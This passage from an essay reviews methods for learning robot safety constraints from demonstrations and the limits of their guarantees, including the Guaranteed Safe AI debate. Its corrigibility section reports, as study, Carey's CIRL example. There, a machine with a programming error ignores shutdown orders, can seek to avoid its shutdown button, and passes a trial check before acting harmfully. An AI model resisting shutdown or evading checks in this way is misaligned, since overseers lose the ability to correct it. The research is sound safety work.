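where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose B is the distance to a wall in metres and α(B) is simply B per second. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away. At the wall it may not move closer at all. A standard theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, a robot that starts where B ≥ 0 and always satisfies the inequality stays there forever.

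Engineers usually construct B from a known failure set. Yang and Sibai instead train it with a variant of the multi-task game from Kim and colleagues:

1. A controller that knows the task but not the danger drives a simulated robot.
2. The learned constraint labels each state the robot visits as safe or unsafe.
3. A neural network learns B from these labels.
4. The robot drives again with the new filter, and the constraint network learns to tell the states it visits from those the expert visited.
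5. The process repeats with the updated constraint.

To save time, most of their experiments train B only in the last round and use a rough search over possible actions before that.

The barrier theorem guarantees only that the robot stays where B ≥ 0. This keeps the robot safe if that set doesn't overlap the failure set, but here nobody has written the failure set down. To connect the two sets, Yang and Sibai rely on the theorem by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal learner recovers exactly the backward reachable tube. They also assume that the demonstrations cover the safe states well enough, and expect the constraint to be too cautious where coverage is poor. But they trained the quadcopter's constraint on 60 recorded flights, which is far from ideal, and a constraint learned under those conditions can also be too permissive.

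The robot may not even obey the learned constraint. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that neural barrier functions are easier to build but aren't guaranteed to be correct, because training on a sample of states doesn't ensure that the inequality holds in every state. We therefore don't know δ for this system either.

They tested the filter in simulation and compared it with one trained in the same way on true labels:

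| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Reached goal, learned labels | Reached goal, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadcopter avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels did well in three of the tasks. On the quadcopter, the filter trained with them crashed in 17.1% of runs. This is a clear improvement on two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations, which crashed in 65.7% and 75% of runs, but it is still more than eleven times the rate with true labels. Training B in every round lowered the crash rate to 9.3%. Since the two filters differ mainly in their labels, the remaining gap of about 8 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much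 errors in the learned constraint raise the crash rate.

Yang and Sibai could measure this only because they had written every failure set themselves. Nobody has a failure set for tailgating to count violations against. The same difficulty affects the threshold above which the filter treats a state as unsafe. Yang and Sibai set it between 0.3 and 0.6, report that performance is highly sensitive to it, and suggest trying several values on validation data. An engineer who compares those values by counting collisions must already know what counts as a collision.

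### Where checking can stop

To check a learned constraint, an engineer needs a standard to compare it with. A written rule may contain mistakes, and if a complete rule existed, nobody would have needed to learn the constraint. Another learned constraint would need its own check, so the engineer eventually has to accept some standard without proving it.

One option is to write a small set of rules by hand for the worst dangers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes this for AI agents. Engineers specify the safety objectives separately and rank them above the task, so the agent considers the task reward only among actions that meet those objectives. To justify keeping them separate, the paper proves that an agent maximizing a single reward can't meet five standard criteria for accepting shutdown and correction in every environment of a certain kind, in which the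 agent can also tamper with its reward. Hand-written rules can work well for the dangers they cover, but they don't protect against others. For example, a rule against hitting people doesn't prevent damage to a cable.

An engineer can also test the constraint on examples that people have labelled. If the labels are right, this shows how often the constraint is wrong on similar examples. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar test in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They suggest that its failure rate under the same conditions is then probably below one per million miles. This is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing. They add that conditions can change, for example if people start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars. In the corridor, a thousand test trips from the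 start to the goal would provide no evidence about trips from the storeroom.

Another option is to state an assumption about the demonstrator, such as "the driver was safe and nearly optimal", and prove everything else from it. Other people can then see and dispute what the proof depends on. But the recordings can't settle that dispute, because a false assumption may fit them perfectly.

Finally, the engineer can rely on a supervisor to stop the robot, but the supervisor has to recognize the danger in time and the robot has to obey.

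### When a wrong model removes the reason to obey

Some researchers have tried to make obedience follow from the machine's uncertainty about what people want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a machine share a reward function, but only the person knows it. If the person orders the machine to shut down, the order is evidence that continuing would be bad, so the machine has a reason to obey. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate about whether this kind of conditional obedience is desirable or a flaw.

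*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can remove the safety guarantee. In a simple game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 point to the person and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 points or −50.

In 10% of games, a sign error in the machine's program makes it calculate the value as 2 + 52θ instead, which gives either 2 points or 54. Both are more than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. It is still uncertain about θ, but learning θ would no longer change its choice.

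The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of games, and the person loses 50 points in each. Even if every other game scored the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates an expected gain from continuing.

The outcome improves if programmers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it does something else, which earns 0.9 points on average. But this fails if the machine can avoid the situation where the shutdown button works.

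Carey also considers giving the machine as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. The machine then won't avoid the button if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but even a small gain is enough to make the machine avoid it, and the large loss returns.

Earlier theorems showed that a CIRL machine's departures from human orders do no harm on average, but they assumed that its beliefs about θ were correct given the evidence. One proposed safeguard checks the machine's model by having it obey for a trial period and comparing the person's orders with its predictions. But suppose a programming error makes the machine treat shutting down and a harmful action as the same thing. Each time the person orders a shutdown, the machine records a correct prediction. It passes the trial and then carries out the harmful action. The check fails because it relies on the same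 faulty categories as the model.

Carey would stop the regress at a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously and works even when much of the system is wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

A later paper, *Human Control* (2023), proves that a CIRL system will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. One is that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Another is that the system knows what the person has observed, which would not be true if a supervisor saw the cable but the robot's camera didn't.

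### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general design for AI systems with safety guarantees. A *world model* predicts the effects of the system's actions, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The guarantee is therefore relative to the specification.

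"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of obtaining a specification from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where it captures everything people might want in every context. At level 3, people write rules by hand for limited properties. A learned constraint would probably belong at level 4, which combines a logical rule, such as "never enter a forbidden state", with neural networks that recognize the concepts in that rule.

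They are cautious about learning the specification as a reward function because this has the same problems of ambiguity and wrong assumptions as learning a constraint, and the result is hard to interpret. They conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can reliably provide specifications.

Errors in the world model are sometimes easier to account for than errors in the specification. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 100, that is about 90%. To account for errors in the specification in a similar way, an engineer would need to know how likely it is to be wrong in the situations the system will encounter.

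Critics doubt that these guarantees would cover much of what matters. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Verifying software on the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars ruled out certain bugs but did not guarantee a landing. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

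In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann makes several suggestions that bear on errors in the specification:

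- **Specify only which states to avoid, and do so conservatively.** This is easier than specifying everything people want. But the engineer has to know which choice is conservative, and in the corridor a ban on A alone may have looked cautious enough.
- **Verify only that a simple backup controller can still return the system to safety.** This makes the proof easier, but somebody still has to define "safety". A backup controller that treats B as safe would not protect the cable.
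- **Monitor the system while it runs and switch to a safer mode if its observations don't match the predictions.** This can reveal a wrong world model. In the storeroom example, however, the robot moves exactly as the map predicts, so the monitor would have nothing to report unless it could detect the cable.
- **Make the specification explicit so that many people can inspect it.** Anyone who knew about the cable would see at once that "never enter A" was the wrong rule.

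Inspection seems to me the most useful of these when the constraint is a short list of rules, but it helps much less when the constraint is a neural network whose parameters nobody can interpret.

One commenter who works on the approach argues that, with proofs about each component, the remaining error could come only from a mismatch between the world and either the model or the specification. This seems right, and it would help engineers know where to look for mistakes. It also means that the proofs would leave the learned constraint as uncertain as before.

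In the exchange about DNA synthesis machines, Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence safe for humans would require far more biology than anyone knows. Steve Omohundro, another of the framework's authors, replies in a comment that the machine would only have to refuse sequences missing from an approved list, which a biosafety board could draw up. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine makes only sequences on the list, but whether those sequences are safe would still depend on the board.

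### Comparing learned constraints with hand-written ones

Hand-written constraints contain mistakes too. The bound P(true violation) ≤ δ + q also applies to them, where q is the probability of entering a state that the written rule wrongly allows. Carey's machine failed because of a programmer's sign error, and a coarse hand-written rule let the humanoid robot make unintended contact in three of nine runs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to their approach.

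Learned and hand-written constraints should therefore be compared by how often each leads to violations in practice. If robots break the true constraint in 2% of runs with the best hand-written rule and in 1% with a learned one, the learned one is safer, even though neither is correct. Yang and Sibai didn't make this comparison in their experiments. They compared learned labels with true ones, which an engineer who has to write a rule for tailgating doesn't have.

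A useful comparison would involve training a separate policy against each constraint, because training will push each policy toward the gaps in its own constraint. It would also include a count of the tasks each robot fails to complete, because a robot that never moves has no violations. People would have to judge the runs, which again requires a standard. But recognizing tailgating in a recording is often easier than writing a rule that covers every case, so people's judgments could be a better standard than either constraint, at least where the judges agree.

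An average can also hide a serious error. If the robot crosses the cable every time it runs one errand in a hundred and never on the others, it breaks the true constraint in only 1% of runs overall, but anyone who sends it on that errand should expect a damaged cable. An engineer who hears about the damage can often fix a written rule by finding and changing the faulty line, but may have to collect new demonstrations and retrain a neural network, which can introduce errors elsewhere.

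A hand-written rule is probably better for a danger that people can define precisely, such as touching the wrong switch. The case for learning the constraint is stronger for a danger like tailgating, where the right distance depends on traffic and weather.

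## Guarantees that allow for errors in the constraint

The engineer has to assume something about the demonstrators, the constraint or the conditions in which the robot will work in order to limit q, the chance that the robot enters the falsely permitted region while obeying its learned constraint. Most of the methods below also make the robot turn down tasks it could have done safely.

### Acting only where every possible constraint agrees

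After three drives through the long corridor, seven ways of labelling A, B and C fit the recordings. Instead of picking one, the engineer can restrict the robot to the cells that all seven allow, which keeps it out of the short corridor and away from the cable.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) proves that its method can identify part of the true safe region and part of the true forbidden region with certainty. A cell is certainly allowed if every labelling that fits the data allows it, and certainly forbidden if every such labelling forbids it. Once the driver in the corridor has also fetched parcels from A and C, those two cells are certainly allowed and B is certainly forbidden.

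To be safe, the robot has to stay in the cells that are certainly allowed. In their 2018 paper, Chou and colleagues offered a guaranteed subset of the forbidden region, but a robot that avoids only this subset can still enter the rest of the region. After the first three drives the subset is empty, so such a robot would drive straight over the cable.

On a grid, the cells that are safe under every labelling that fits the data are exactly those that a demonstrator visited. If no demonstrator visited a cell, any labelling that fits the data still fits when we forbid that cell too. The robot can therefore recombine pieces of demonstrated routes but can't enter a new cell.

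The learner can infer more if the engineer knows the shape of the constraint. Suppose the robot must stay at least a certain distance from a vase, and only that distance is unknown. A demonstrator who passes at 40 centimetres shows that the robot may go anywhere at least that far from the vase, including parts of the room that nobody visited. If the learner also infers that a shortcut passing at 30 centimetres breaks the constraint, then everywhere within 30 centimetres is forbidden, and only the ring between the two distances remains undecided.

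To infer that a shortcut is forbidden, the learner needs to know the reward, the dynamics, and a limit on how much worse the demonstration is than the best allowed route. If the driver's six-step route is at most 20% longer than the best allowed route, that route takes at least five steps, so the four-step corridor must contain something forbidden. With a limit of 50%, the best allowed route could take four steps, and the learner can't infer from the drives whether the corridor is forbidden.

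The certainly allowed cells on a grid don't depend on any of this, because they require only that the driver was safe and that the constraint is a fixed rule about cells. The second requirement fails in the kitchen example. Every demonstration kept the arm over the left half of the stove, so a grid of arm positions would mark those positions as certainly allowed, even after somebody moved the hot pan there.

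### Mixing safe demonstrations

Some constraints limit how much of something happens during a run rather than allowing or forbidding individual cells. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose CoCoRL, a method for learning such limits, in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. The learner doesn't need to know what the demonstrators wanted or whether they were good at getting it, as long as every demonstrated policy was safe.

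The engineer first lists features of the robot's behavior. Let F(π) be the average totals of these features over a run of policy π. CoCoRL assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, so J(π, c) = w · F(π) for some unknown weights w. Now take demonstrated policies π₁ to πₖ, all of which keep their average cost within the limit d, and mixing weights m₁ to mₖ that are at least zero and add up to one. If a new policy has F(π) = Σ mᵢF(πᵢ), then

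J(π, c) = w · F(π) = Σ mᵢ (w · F(πᵢ)) = Σ mᵢ J(πᵢ, c) ≤ Σ mᵢ d = d

The new policy is therefore safe. The argument holds for any w and d, so it covers any number of constraints at once, even though the learner knows none of them. The points the engineer can reach by mixing form the *convex hull* of the demonstrations.

Suppose the first feature is the share of a trip that a car spends close to the vehicle ahead, and the second is the share it spends driving fast. One safe driver has feature values (0.2, 0.6) and another has (0.6, 0.2). A car that copies each driver on half of its trips averages (0.4, 0.4), so CoCoRL certifies it as safe.

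It doesn't certify (0.5, 0.5). The true constraint might limit the sum of the two shares to 0.8, which both drivers reach exactly and the new policy exceeds. It might instead limit each share to 0.6, which would allow (0.5, 0.5), but the demonstrations can't show which constraint is the true one.

CoCoRL also does not certify (0.3, 0.3), which is lower on both features, because a feature could be something a driver needs enough of, such as distance from other cars. An engineer who knows that lowering either feature never increases the danger can certify this point too.

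Lindner and colleagues prove that no policy outside the hull can be certified as safe without further assumptions. The true constraints could be the sides of the hull itself, in which case all the demonstrators would satisfy them and any policy outside the hull would break at least one.

CoCoRL's guarantee depends on the choice of features. Suppose one driver passes a tree a metre to the left, another passes it a metre to the right, and the only feature is the car's average sideways position. A car that drives into the tree has an average position of zero, halfway between the two, so CoCoRL would certify it as safe. The proof fails because hitting the tree isn't a weighted sum of sideways positions. If there are finitely many states and actions, the engineer can avoid this problem by using the number of visits to each state-action pair as the features, but the robot then has far less freedom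 to do anything new.

A real learner also has to estimate the feature averages from recordings. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many it needs. For example, with two demonstrated policies, two features, one constraint and a discount of 0.9, total cost can range from 0 to 10. By their formula, about 3,700 recordings of each policy ensure with 95% confidence that the new policy exceeds the limit by no more than 0.1. However, their proof appears to leave out a square. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives about 18,400 recordings of each policy.

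### Driving through an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator, where a car had to turn left, turn right or go straight at a four-way intersection. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with different goals and preferences but the same constraints, including speed limits and a minimum distance from other vehicles.

With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies that were both safe and good at the task. With fewer, the search sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car then stood still before the intersection. Every policy it did find inside the hull satisfied the true constraints.

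The comparison policies, learned by inverse reinforcement learning, usually avoided crashes because crashes also lowered their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when obeying these would have reduced the reward. They broke the constraints much more often on a new task.

A second comparison was an idealized form of imitation that kept the demonstrated policies and chose the best one for each new task. It did better than CoCoRL when the tasks and traffic stayed the same. It performed poorly when the car had to go straight but the demonstrators had only turned left or right. It also became unsafe when the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive.

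CoCoRL remained safe in both cases because its safety proof depends on the new policy's feature averages, not on how the traffic behaves. If other drivers become more aggressive, the car has to change its driving to keep those averages inside the hull. Imitation repeats the old driving, so its averages change with the traffic.

These tests favored CoCoRL because the true constraints were weighted sums of features that the researchers gave it. The method may also need many demonstrations when the safe region has a complicated shape. Lindner and colleagues prove that if each demonstrator is optimal and the region has four corners, 349 demonstrations are enough for a 95% chance of losing no reward. For a region with 100 corners, the bound rises to about 15,200 demonstrations. The number of corners can grow very quickly as the engineer adds features.

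### Putting a probability on each constraint

The methods so far treat a constraint as either possible or impossible. A Bayesian learner gives each constraint a probability. It starts with a *prior*, its probabilities before seeing any data, and updates them after each demonstration. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the prior gives every constraint the same probability, the updated probability of a constraint is proportional to the probability of the demonstrations under that constraint. Their algorithm looks only for the most likely constraint, while a Bayesian method keeps the probabilities of all the constraints.

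After three drives through the long corridor, with β = 1, the labelling that allows A, B and C is very unlikely, and the other seven have almost equal probabilities. Four of those seven forbid B, so the probability that B is forbidden is about 4/7, or 57%. The same is true of A and C.

If the learner instead starts by assuming that each cell has a 10% chance of being forbidden, independently of the others, the probability for B is about 37% rather than 57%. More drives through the long corridor would hardly change either number, so both depend mostly on the engineer's choice of prior.

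*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes earlier Bayesian methods, including one for discrete states and actions that Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown introduced in 2022, for computing a distribution and then using its average as the constraint. In the corridor, the average is 0.57 for each cell. If the robot avoids every cell above 0.5, it avoids all three, but if it avoids only cells above 0.6, it drives over the cable. Neither threshold corresponds to any level of confidence that the robot will be safe.

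An engineer who wants 90% confidence needs a forbidden set that contains the true one with at least 90% probability. Forbidding only A and B isn't enough, because this covers only three of the seven likely labellings. The robot has to forbid all three cells, as it did when it acted only where every constraint allowed it to.

### Choosing a level of confidence

Subramanian and colleagues built a method called CA-ICRL that lets the engineer set this level. It estimates the fraction of people who would judge each trajectory safe, and represents the uncertainty in that estimate with a Beta distribution. This is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, and its two parameters act roughly as counts of the evidence for and against safety.

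Suppose a trajectory has eight pieces of evidence in its favor and none against. The average of the distribution is then 0.9. CA-ICRL instead uses the value that the true fraction exceeds with the chosen confidence, which is 0.77 at 90% confidence and 0.60 at 99%. With 98 pieces of evidence in favor, these values rise to 0.98 and 0.95. The robot is therefore more cautious when the engineer asks for more confidence or when there is less data.

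In practice, the evidence comes from a neural network that compares the trajectory with each demonstration. The aim is to learn a constraint that, with the chosen probability, is at least as strict as the true one. Such a constraint has no falsely permitted region, so a confidence of 70% would limit q to 30%.

Subramanian and colleagues tried the method on five simulated robots with a confidence of 70%. The share of runs with a violation was below 30% for four of them. The exception was a pendulum that earned more reward on the forbidden side of its limit, and every method they tested did badly on that task. They also varied the confidence from 30% to 90% for a walking robot. Higher confidence led to fewer violations but less reward.

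The engineer also uses reward to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. The engineer sets a confidence level and a target reward, then collects more data if the robot misses the target, which lets the learner loosen the constraint. At 80% confidence, the walker had violations in fewer than 20% of runs with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, but it earned more reward with the larger sets. The robot reaches the target once its constraint is loose enough, so reaching it doesn't show that the constraint is right.

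Even when the intended confidence level is achieved, it holds only on average across many trained robots. An engineer who trains a single robot gets one constraint. At 70% confidence, if that constraint is among the 30% that may be wrong, the robot may break the true constraint on every run. A violation in almost 30% of runs would also be far too many for most robots near people. Subramanian and colleagues found that confidence levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance in their tests, which suggests that 99.9% would greatly reduce the reward.

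The method also assumes a known reward and demonstrators who never make mistakes, and its confidence estimates are only as reliable as the network's measure of how similar trajectories are. Subramanian and colleagues checked its predictions on 500 labelled trajectories and found them better calibrated than an earlier method's for four of the robots and about the same for the pendulum. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee that a robot will obey the true constraint.

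### Counting runs without a violation

Another approach is to test the finished robot without changing the learned constraint. People watch a number of runs and mark each one as safe or unsafe by their own standard. Because their standard is the true constraint, the test covers both kinds of failure in the bound δ + q.

Suppose the robot violates the true constraint in a share p of its runs. The probability that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the engineer wants 95% confidence that p is below 1%, a robot with p = 1% must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

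0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The engineer therefore needs 299 runs without a violation, or 2,995 if the limit is 0.1%. The number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the limit. By this rule, a self-driving car would need three million miles without a failure to support a limit of one failure per million miles. The test that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss used one million miles.

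A plan that tolerates one violation needs 473 runs for the 1% limit, and the engineer has to choose it before testing starts. If the engineer sees a violation on run 200, corrects the constraint and keeps counting, the total combines runs from two different robots, neither of which has passed the test.

Testing many robots and keeping the one that passes causes a similar error. If 20 robots each have a true violation rate of 1%, each has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. The chance that at least one passes is 64%.

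The calculation has the great advantage of assuming nothing about how the robot learned its constraint. But it assumes that the labels are right and that the test runs are an independent sample of the runs the robot will do later. For example, three hundred runs in a kitchen where the hot pan is always on the right give no evidence about a pan on the left. The claim is also no longer valid once somebody retrains the policy or changes the setting.

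This method doesn't reduce the robot's performance, but people have to watch every run, and an unsafe robot does real damage during the test. It is better suited to failure rates of one in a hundred than one in a million.

### A filter that adjusts to its own errors

Conformal prediction is a more refined way to learn from past errors. Suppose an engineer has checked 99 of a program's predictions and listed the errors from smallest to largest. If the next case is of the same kind as the others, there is at least a 90% chance that its error will be no larger than the 90th on the list. This holds however bad the program is, because a bad program has larger errors on the list.

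Each state of a moving robot depends on the one before, so the states are not interchangeable in this way. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) therefore uses an adaptive version of conformal inference in a method called ACoFi.

Their robot has one policy for its task and another, also learned, that tries to stay safe. A safety critic, like the one in Tabbara and colleagues' filter, gives each proposed action a learned safety value. An ordinary filter switches to the safe policy when this value falls below a fixed threshold. ACoFi changes the threshold as the robot moves:

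1. It estimates the safety value of the next action and subtracts a margin based on the size of past errors.
2. If the result is too low, the safe policy takes over.
3. After the action, it updates the estimate with the new camera image and records how far the first estimate was too high.
4. If the error was larger than the margin, it makes the margin more cautious. Otherwise it relaxes the margin slightly.

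In the first experiment, the engineer set a target for the margin to fail on 20% of steps. Each failure moved the setting that controls the margin by 0.04 towards caution, and each success moved it back by 0.01. These changes cancel out only when there are four successes for every failure, which is a failure rate of 20%. Over a long run, the share of failures therefore approaches 20%, whatever the robot encounters.

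Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It allows errors on a fifth of the steps, doesn't specify which ones, and doesn't show that the safe policy is actually safe. The allowed error rate also takes many steps to fall close to a fifth. If the setting starts at 0.2, the theorem allows the margin to fail on up to 37% of the first 100 steps and 23% of the first 600.

The filter was tested on a simulated car that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. Under the training conditions, the car spent an average of 15.0 of about 600 steps below the safety limit without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and none with ACoFi. When random disturbances affected both its speed and its steering, the averages were 17.8, 3.4 and 2.4 steps. The car always reached its goal.

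A harder task, with movable obstacles and only camera images to go by, gave these averages for runs of 1,000 steps:

| Controller | Steps below the safety limit | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, 50% target | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, 20% target | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

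Huriot and colleagues emphasize that the strictest version of ACoFi reduced unsafe steps sevenfold compared with the fixed threshold while reaching only about 30% fewer goals. This is a good result, but with either filter the robot reached about one goal per run, compared with about six without a filter.

The table reports steps on which the learned safety value was too low, not steps on which the robot touched an obstacle. The theorem is also about this value. After each step, ACoFi compares one of its own estimates with a later one, but it receives no information about whether the robot did any harm. If the learned constraint leaves out a hazard, both estimates can be high and agree while the robot drives into the hazard. This was very unlikely in these experiments because the researchers trained the safety value on the true distance to the nearest obstacle.

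### Why safety margins don't fix a wrong constraint

ACoFi deals with errors in the safe set that the learner computes from a constraint, but the constraint itself may also be wrong. Both errors are possible for the car that needs 25 metres to stop before a tree. If the constraint includes the tree but the filter starts to brake at 20 metres, the safe set is wrong. If the constraint leaves out the tree, the constraint is wrong, even if the filter has computed everything else correctly.

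*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a margin can make up for the first kind of error. An engineer supplies a function h(x) that is at most zero in allowed states. The system then learns a barrier function that scores actions directly, so the filter doesn't need a model of how the robot moves. One version learns from an expert controller that is already safe.

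Write b for the learned barrier value of the robot's current state, where values up to zero are safe. In the absence of errors, the expert's next action brings the value to at most βb, where β is a number between 0 and 1 (a different β from the one that describes a demonstrator's care). The value therefore never rises above zero. The proof relies on two inequalities, and with a learned function each may fail by up to ε. The next value is then at most

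βb + 2ε

If b is at most 2ε/(1 − β), the next value is too, because β · 2ε/(1 − β) + 2ε = 2ε/(1 − β). The errors can therefore add up to at most this amount. He and colleagues tighten the original constraint by the same amount, so that the robot still satisfies it even with the largest possible errors. They also loosen the filter's test slightly so that at least one action always passes.

The margin can be large, especially when β is close to 1. Suppose h measures distance from a wall, and ε is 5 centimetres. With β = 0.5, the robot has to stay an extra 20 centimetres from the wall. With β = 0.9, the extra distance is a metre, which leaves practically no room in a corridor two metres wide, and with β = 0.99 it is 10 metres. The engineer also needs a value of ε that holds throughout the safe set, and He and colleagues offer no guarantee for the version that uses reinforcement learning, because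 its errors may have no limit.

None of this checks whether h is correct. In the kitchen example, h would keep the arm on the left half of the stove, and a margin of 20 centimetres would keep it even further left, away from the cold burner and closer to the pan. The error ε could still be zero, because it measures only how well the barrier function fits the constraint that the engineer supplied.

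A margin can compensate for an error in the learned constraint if the engineer knows a bound on that error. Suppose the learned h differs from the true one by at most η in every state. Adding η to the margin, for a total of η + 2ε/(1 − β), then ensures that the robot satisfies the true constraint. This would work for a learned boundary that is slightly out of place. For example, ICSDICE learned one boundary at −3.99 when the true one was at −3.0, so a margin of one unit would have been enough.

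The engineer can check ε by comparing the barrier function with a known h, but can't check η this way because it depends on a true constraint that nobody has written down. A missing hazard also makes η very large. If the learned constraint leaves out the cable, the spot where the cable lies may count as three metres from anything forbidden. A margin wide enough to cover that error would keep the robot three metres away from every hazard the constraint does include, and in most buildings the robot would hardly be able to move.
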